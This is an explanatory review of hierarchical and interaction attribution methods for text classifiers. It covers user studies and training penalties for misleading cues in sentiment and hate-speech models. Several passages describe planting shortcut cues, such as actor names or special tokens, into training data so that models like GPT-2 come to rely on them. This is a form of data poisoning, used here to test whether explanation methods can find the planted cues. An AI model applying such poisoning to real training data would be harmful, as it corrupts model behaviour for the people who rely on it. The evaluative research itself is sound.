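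The experiments don't test the tree methods. Jumelet notes that the extensions of contextual decomposition, in which he includes HEDGE, allow only adjacent groups to interact, so they couldn't connect two distant brackets. The experiments also cover only pairs of symbols. The results therefore support the Shapley interaction index, which HEDGE approximates, but not HEDGE's approximation or any method of building a tree from interactions.

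### From brackets to English

Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to RoBERTa, fine-tuned on CoLA to judge whether an English sentence is grammatical. No one knows the true interactions here, so they checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on, according to a dependency parser. The sentences had at most 14 tokens, which made exact Shapley calculations possible.

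| Method | Zeros | Padding | Words sampled by frequency | Words sampled jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | not run | not run |

Many of the scores are well above chance, so the interactions follow grammatical structure to some extent. But English words often depend on a neighbour, so a ranking by distance alone might also beat 0.5 and would be a useful control. The scores also fall as sentences get longer, with a correlation of −0.38 for group ablation with padding.

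The stand-ins rank in a completely different order for RoBERTa than for the artificial languages. Zeros were among the worst choices for the artificial languages and are among the best for RoBERTa. Jumelet and Zuidema give two possible explanations. Results on small languages may not generalise to large models, or they may generalise well and RoBERTa may rely less on dependency structure than expected. They call the first possibility the Attribution Generalisation problem and leave it open.

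For ordinary sentiment classifiers, the artificial languages are most useful for exposing a method's failures. If a method can't find the one relevant pair in "aabcb", its good results on reviews need some other explanation. Success on these languages is less likely to carry over to reviews, because a single wrong bracket makes a string invalid, whereas a review usually contains several weak and partly redundant signs of the same opinion. The network also has to learn the bracket rule to solve its task, while a sentiment classifier can do well without learning negation properly. The lesson that probably carries over is that researchers should test an interaction measure together with its stand-in, because how well each works depends on the other.

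### Planting evidence in a text classifier

A compromise is to keep real text and add a small rule to it. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) insert special tokens into copies of real training examples and let those tokens determine the label. They train one model on the original data and one on a mix of original and altered examples, and check that both do about equally well on normal texts. They then measure accuracy on texts that all contain the shortcut, to verify that the second model uses it. Finally, they check whether each attribution method ranks the planted tokens first.

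Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, use a less artificial signal. They insert actors' names into film reviews so that one actor appears only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. Even when only 0.3% of the training reviews contain these names, GPT-2's accuracy on positive reviews falls from 84% to 54% when the "negative" actor replaces the original one. This drop shows that the model relies on the names.

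They then test whether attribution scores separate the planted name from a random name. Their method, which traces the output of selected attention heads back to tokens, does about as well as LIME, and both do better than Integrated Gradients. Their method separates the scores by a wider margin, which makes it easier to set a threshold, and takes one run instead of 3,000.

An actor's name is a natural word group, but this experiment doesn't test group attribution. Eshuijs and colleagues score a name by the sum or the maximum of its tokens' scores, which is reasonable if either half of the name is enough to identify the actor. A test of group attribution would need to plant "Morgan Freeman" as the signal and have other Morgans and other Freemans appear equally often in both classes.

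In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) directly studies interactions in classifiers that receive the possible classes as text along with the input. Brom analyses single decisions as coalition games, the setting in which Shapley values are defined. He reports that words and pairs of words are enough for short inputs, and that interaction indices detect redundant evidence even when a commercial service rounds its probabilities to two decimals. However, no method tested gives well-calibrated uncertainty intervals for a word's effect under that rounding.

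The result on redundancy suggests that the indices can find overlap between words like "superb" and "wonderful". It does not show how well they find synergy, the kind of interaction that makes "not bad" favourable. The obvious test would be to plant synergistic interactions in the training data.

Synergy is hard to plant because a model can often learn a simpler rule. Suppose "blue lamp" marks positive reviews and the intended margins are 0 for "blue", 0 for "lamp" and 3.0 for both. If the two words rarely appear apart in training, the model might instead learn 1.5 for each. The model would still classify every planted review correctly, but the second difference would be 3.0 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 0 = 0. A faithful method should report no interaction, and a test based on the intended rule would count that as an error.

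A planted test for trees would therefore need training texts in which "blue" and "lamp" also appear separately in both classes. Before scoring any method, the researchers would measure the margin with neither word, with each word alone and with both, and keep only models that have learned the combination. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) uses a similar set of four evaluations on models of tabular data to separate a feature's standalone effect from its interaction with the other features. The researchers could then check whether each method's tree contains a group with exactly those two words. Placing the words side by side in half of the texts and ten words apart in the other half would also show how much the contiguity rule limits a method's ability to recover a known group.

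## Using the trees to judge and correct a classifier

People can use a tree to decide whether to rely on a classifier, find out why it made a mistake, or change how it learns, though the evidence is better for some of these uses than for others. The papers on ACD, SOC and HEDGE include small studies with readers, and two later papers use group scores during training.

### Choosing the better of two models

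Singh and colleagues asked eleven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning class to pick the more accurate of two sentiment classifiers. One was an LSTM that classified 85.8% of the SST test reviews correctly. The other was the same LSTM with a quarter of its weights randomly permuted, which lowered its accuracy to 79.8%. Each question showed explanations of how both models had classified two reviews. Each model was right about one review and wrong about the other, so students couldn't choose by counting correct predictions.

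Every student answered three such questions for each of four methods. On SST, students did better than chance only with ACD and CD. ACD's lead over Integrated Gradients and occlusion was statistically significant, but its lead over CD was not.

The comparison with CD matters most here, because the bottom row of an ACD tree consists of CD scores for single words. The study therefore supports the scores but doesn't show that the tree helps people judge a text classifier. It was also too small to rule out such a benefit. Eleven students answered three questions per method, so each percentage is based on 33 answers and has a standard error of up to nine points. On ImageNet photographs, ACD was the only method that beat chance, but the p-values for its leads over the other methods were between 0.07 and 0.15.

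The task was also easier in one respect than a real choice between models. Permuting weights at random probably produces erratic scores, which a reader can spot by looking for words with the wrong colour. A classifier that has learned a misleading pattern from its data may instead produce scores that look sensible.

### Trust in a prediction

In the second part of the study, the students saw four explanations of the same prediction and ranked them by how much each made them trust the model. On SST, ACD ranked significantly higher than the other three methods, including CD. The tree therefore increased the students' trust, although it hadn't clearly improved their choices in the first part.

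For this part, Singh and colleagues used only correct predictions from the more accurate model, so more trust was always appropriate. The study couldn't detect whether the tree raised trust just as much for wrong predictions, which would make readers worse at deciding when to rely on the model.

Jin and colleagues used the same ranking question. For BERT on SST-2, they displayed every method's scores on the review's existing parse tree, so only the scores differed. SOC ranked significantly higher than ACD and GradSHAP. In a second test, participants ranked explanations of an LSTM trained on TACRED, a dataset for classifying the relation between two people, organisations or other items in a sentence. SCD ranked highest, well ahead of CD and Direct Feed. The TACRED explanations again covered only correct predictions. The paper reports p-values but not the number of participants.

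These rankings probably reflect plausibility to a large extent. SOC's phrase scores agree better with human sentiment labels than ACD's do, so we would expect people to prefer them. Suppose a classifier labels a review negative because it mentions a particular actor. A faithful explanation would highlight the name, and readers should then trust the model less. But people would rank an explanation that wrongly highlighted "dull" above the faithful one.

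### Guessing the model's prediction

To evaluate HEDGE, Chen and colleagues asked nine crowd workers to guess an LSTM's predictions for 100 IMDB reviews. The workers saw the review with each method's highest-scoring word or phrase, up to five words long. They could answer "positive" or "negative", or say they couldn't tell. Their guesses matched the prediction 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME, 82% with leave-one-out and 68% with ACD.

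With only 100 reviews, the gap between HEDGE and LIME could easily be due to chance. LIME and leave-one-out score single words, so showing a phrase instead helped little, if at all. The study also didn't test the tree, because workers saw only one group from it.

A bigger problem is that workers could see the review. The LSTM classified 87% of IMDB reviews correctly, so a worker who ignored the explanation and judged the review correctly would match the model about 87% of the time. HEDGE's 89% is hardly better. The low scores of some other methods suggest that workers tried to answer from the highlighted words, but the study needed a control group that saw only the review.

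With HEDGE's explanations of BERT, the guesses matched only 75% of the time, although BERT was the most accurate of the three models tested. Chen and colleagues see a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But the low figure could reflect a weakness of HEDGE as much as a property of BERT, because HEDGE relies on isolated scores, which worked poorly for BERT in the tests by Jin and colleagues.

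Even if workers guessed every prediction correctly, that wouldn't show that the explanations were faithful. A program could look up the predicted class and highlight whichever words a sentiment dictionary lists for that class. Workers would then guess almost every prediction correctly, although the program never examined what the model did with the words. In the example with the actor's name, workers could guess the prediction from the wrong explanation but not from the faithful one.

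In a more demanding task, readers would predict the model's output for a changed text. Someone who has seen the tree for "not very good" could say how the model will classify "not good", and a dictionary lookup wouldn't help much. Such a study should include texts the model misclassified and compare the tree with a plain list of the same scores.

### Tracing one error

A tree can also suggest why a classifier failed. Singh and colleagues show an ACD tree for a negative review that their LSTM classified as positive. In the tree, "a great ensemble cast" has a positive score and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" has a negative one. Both signs are right, and the score becomes wrongly positive only when the two phrases are joined. Singh and colleagues conclude that the LSTM has probably learned a mistaken positive interaction between the phrases.

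The tree doesn't establish that the phrases interact. Suppose they score 3.0 and −2.0. Their sum is 1.0, so the review would be classified as positive even without an interaction. A positive interaction would require a joint score above 1.0. A person reads the second phrase as overruling the first, and a model would need an interaction below −1.0 to do the same. The LSTM's fault may therefore be a missing interaction, in which case the remedy is more training sentences in which a criticism outweighs praise. If the LSTM has instead learned a mistaken interaction, the remedy is to search for misleading examples.

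Different methods can also explain the same error differently. Chen and colleagues compare HEDGE and ACD on another negative review that an LSTM classified as positive. In HEDGE's tree, "bravura" is positive, "emptiness" is negative, and "bravura exercise" turns "in emptiness" positive. ACD scores "bravura" as negative and "emptiness" as positive. Chen and colleagues consider HEDGE's explanation correct because it matches the words' usual sentiment. But the LSTM misclassified this review, so it may have assigned one of the words the wrong sentiment. The two methods also define a span's score differently.

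In their 2021 chapter on reality checks, Singh and colleagues recommend external validation, such as an additional experiment, especially when the model or the interpretation isn't very accurate. Such an experiment can be easy to run on a text classifier. Another pair of HEDGE trees covers a review containing "not a bad", which BERT correctly classified as positive and an LSTM classified as negative. The trees suggest that the LSTM missed the interaction between "not" and "bad". One could check this by writing a few dozen phrases such as "not a bad film" and "not a bad script" and counting the LSTM's errors. If it classified most of them correctly, the cause would have to be elsewhere in the review.

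### From single predictions to general rules

Jin and colleagues also use their scores to extract phrase-level rules. They build a tree with ACD's joining algorithm, using SCD or SOC scores, and keep the groups that score above a threshold. In one TACRED sentence, SCD identifies "a sister" followed by a comma and a person's name as strong evidence for a sibling relation, but CD does not. The patterns extracted with SOC include "chief engineer of the" followed by an organisation, which indicates a leading member, and a nationality followed by "citizen", which indicates a person's origin.

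Context-independent scores suit this purpose, but Jin and colleagues give only examples. They don't report how often the model predicts the relation when the pattern appears, which is easy to count and would show whether the rule holds. They also explained only correct TACRED predictions, so their procedure would miss cases where a rule leads to a wrong prediction. One such case could be "a sister, Mary Agnes, runs the school", since the sister may be a nun.

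Averaging scores over many texts is another way to find what a model relies on. Singh and colleagues averaged each phrase's score over all the ACD trees it appeared in. The top positive phrases, such as "amazing accomplishment", and the top negative ones, such as "bleak and desperate", were sensible. One of the most negative single words was "sleep", which is worth checking because a film can be about sleep without being boring.

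The groups can be topics (sets of words that tend to occur together) as well as phrases. In the 2021 chapter, Singh and colleagues scored topics for a fake-news classifier with 94.8% accuracy. The topic with the highest average score for "fake" included "clinton" and "emails". This suggests that the classifier relies partly on the subject matter of its training period, so it would probably do worse on later news.

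### Penalising a score during training

Once we know that a model relies on the wrong words, we can retrain it with a penalty on their score. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, call their version contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). Training minimises

$$\sum_i\sum_c -y_{i,c}\log f_\theta(x_i)_c \;+\; \lambda\sum_i\sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - t_{i,S}\big\rVert_1$$

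The first part is the usual prediction loss, where $y_{i,c}$ is 1 for the correct class of text $i$ and 0 for the others, and $f_\theta(x_i)_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. In the second part, $\beta(x_{i,S})$ is the CD score of word group $S$, $t_{i,S}$ is the score the user wants it to have, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 95%, but "she" has a score of 1.5 and should have none. The prediction loss is only 0.05. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty adds 0.15, so training now has more to gain from reducing the influence of "she" than from making the prediction more confident. (This leaves out the softmax that Rieger and colleagues first apply to the scores.)

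CD suits a training penalty because it computes its scores during the normal pass through the network. Penalizing those scores therefore needs only ordinary derivatives, whereas penalizing gradient-based scores needs derivatives of derivatives.

Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP by planting misleading cues in the SST training reviews. They then measured an LSTM's accuracy on reviews in which the cues didn't indicate the class.

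| Cue in positive and negative reviews | Share of data with the cue | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "text" and "video" | 100% | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| "a" and "the" | 27% | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "she" and "he" | 2% | 64.2% | 78.0% |

The last row covers only test reviews that contain one of the pronouns. Accuracy on the other reviews didn't change.

The gains are large, but the table has no result for an LSTM trained without planted cues. In the ACD experiments, an LSTM from the same public code reached 86.2% on SST. If that is a fair reference, CDEP recovered nearly two-thirds of the lost accuracy in the first row and just over a third in the second.

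The text experiments also don't compare CDEP with deleting the cue words. "Text" and "video" occurred nowhere else in the dataset, so deleting them would have removed the problem completely. The experiments penalise only single words, so they don't test whether CDEP can penalise a larger group or an interaction.

### Identity terms in hate-speech detection

Deleting words has a real cost when they carry some of the meaning. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, studied BERT classifiers that flag harmless text because it contains words such as "Muslim", "gay" or "black". They added a penalty on the SOC scores of these words:

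$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}' + \alpha\sum_{w\in x\cap S}[\phi(w)]^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}'$ is the ordinary loss, $S$ is a list of identity terms, $\phi(w)$ is the SOC score of word $w$ in text $x$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

SOC averages a word's effect over sampled neighbours, so the penalty can still let that effect vary with context. Suppose "black" adds 1.8 to the margin for hate speech in one context out of ten, where an insult is nearby, and subtracts 0.2 in the other nine. Its average effect is zero, so the penalty is zero too, although the word still matters next to the insult. A penalty on plain occlusion scores would push the effect towards zero in every training text.

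The main experiment used posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. The training set had 24,353 posts, 2,027 of them hateful. Kennedy and colleagues chose 25 identity terms from the words with the highest weights in a linear classifier. To measure false alarms, they collected 12,500 New York Times articles that contain these terms and assumed that none were hate speech. A model that never flags anything would score 100% on this test, so the score is meaningful only alongside results on real hate speech.

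A year later, in *Reproducibility Report*, Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) repeated the experiments, largely with the original code. The table shows results for Gab in per cent. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flags, and F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful.

| Training | Recall | F1 | News accuracy | F1, repeat | News accuracy, repeat |
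|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 66.8 | 67.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Identity terms deleted | 60.1 | 63.4 | 89.8 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 89.4 | 56.5 | 90.2 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1.0 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 90.1 | not reported | not reported |

In the original experiments, the stronger SOC penalty cut false alarms on news articles from about 2,780 to about 1,240. On Gab, F1 fell by 1.2 points and precision fell from 69.9% to 64.3%, so a larger share of the posts the model flagged there were not hateful. The weaker penalty raised F1 by 1.6 points but removed only about a quarter of the false alarms. Both changes in F1 are smaller than the standard deviation of 3.1 points across ten runs of plain BERT, so neither is convincing.

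The SOC penalty's clearest advantage is over deleting the terms. Deletion gave almost the same accuracy on news as the stronger SOC penalty, but the model missed about 35 more of the 372 hateful test posts. SOC's advantage over the occlusion penalty is smaller, at 2.6 points of F1 for about the same news accuracy, and SOC is slower to train. An epoch, or one pass through the training data, took about 5 minutes for plain BERT, 13 with the occlusion penalty and 20 with SOC.

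The replication by Purohit and colleagues supports some of these findings. On Gab, the weaker SOC penalty again improved both F1 and news accuracy, although all the scores were lower than in the original study. On posts from Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum, the benefit disappeared. Kennedy and colleagues had reported that the stronger penalty raised news accuracy from 92.3% to 95.4%, while Purohit and colleagues found a fall from 91.9% to 90.9%. They also tried a Twitter dataset, where both penalties raised F1 by around 15 points or more and plain occlusion did slightly better than SOC. The results therefore support penalising these words more strongly than they support using SOC to do it.

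The stronger penalty also changed performance on other sources of text, with mixed results. When Kennedy and colleagues trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront, it lowered F1 from 42.8 to 39.2. When they trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab, it raised F1 from 53.8 to 56.8.

They also list the words with the highest average SOC scores before and after the weights changed. "Muslim" fell by 1,855 places and "infection" rose by 2,556, which they take as a sign that the model learned more from the surrounding words. The fall of "muslim" is weak evidence, because training directly penalised its score. The fall of "mosques" by 260 places is better evidence, because that word wasn't on the list of penalised terms. But "alive", "ought" and "stayed" also entered the top 20, so the model may have replaced some misleading cues with others. Anyone who uses such a penalty should check for new misleading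 cues afterwards, preferably with a different attribution method.

### A checklist for reading a published tree

1. Output: Find out which class the scores refer to, and whether they are logits or probabilities. A negative score for "good" may only mean that the word counts against a negative prediction.
2. Stand-in: Check what replaced the missing words. If it was padding, ask whether the same groups stand out with a mask token or with deletion.
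3. Score: Check whether a group's score describes its effect in this text, the model's output for the group alone, or an average over other contexts.
4. Joining rule: Check whether a parser supplied the groups and whether distant words could join. A missing group may have been impossible under the rule, whatever the model does with those words.
5. Stability: Look for trees from repeated runs and from paraphrases that leave the output nearly unchanged. If there are none, treat the exact order of the joins as tentative.
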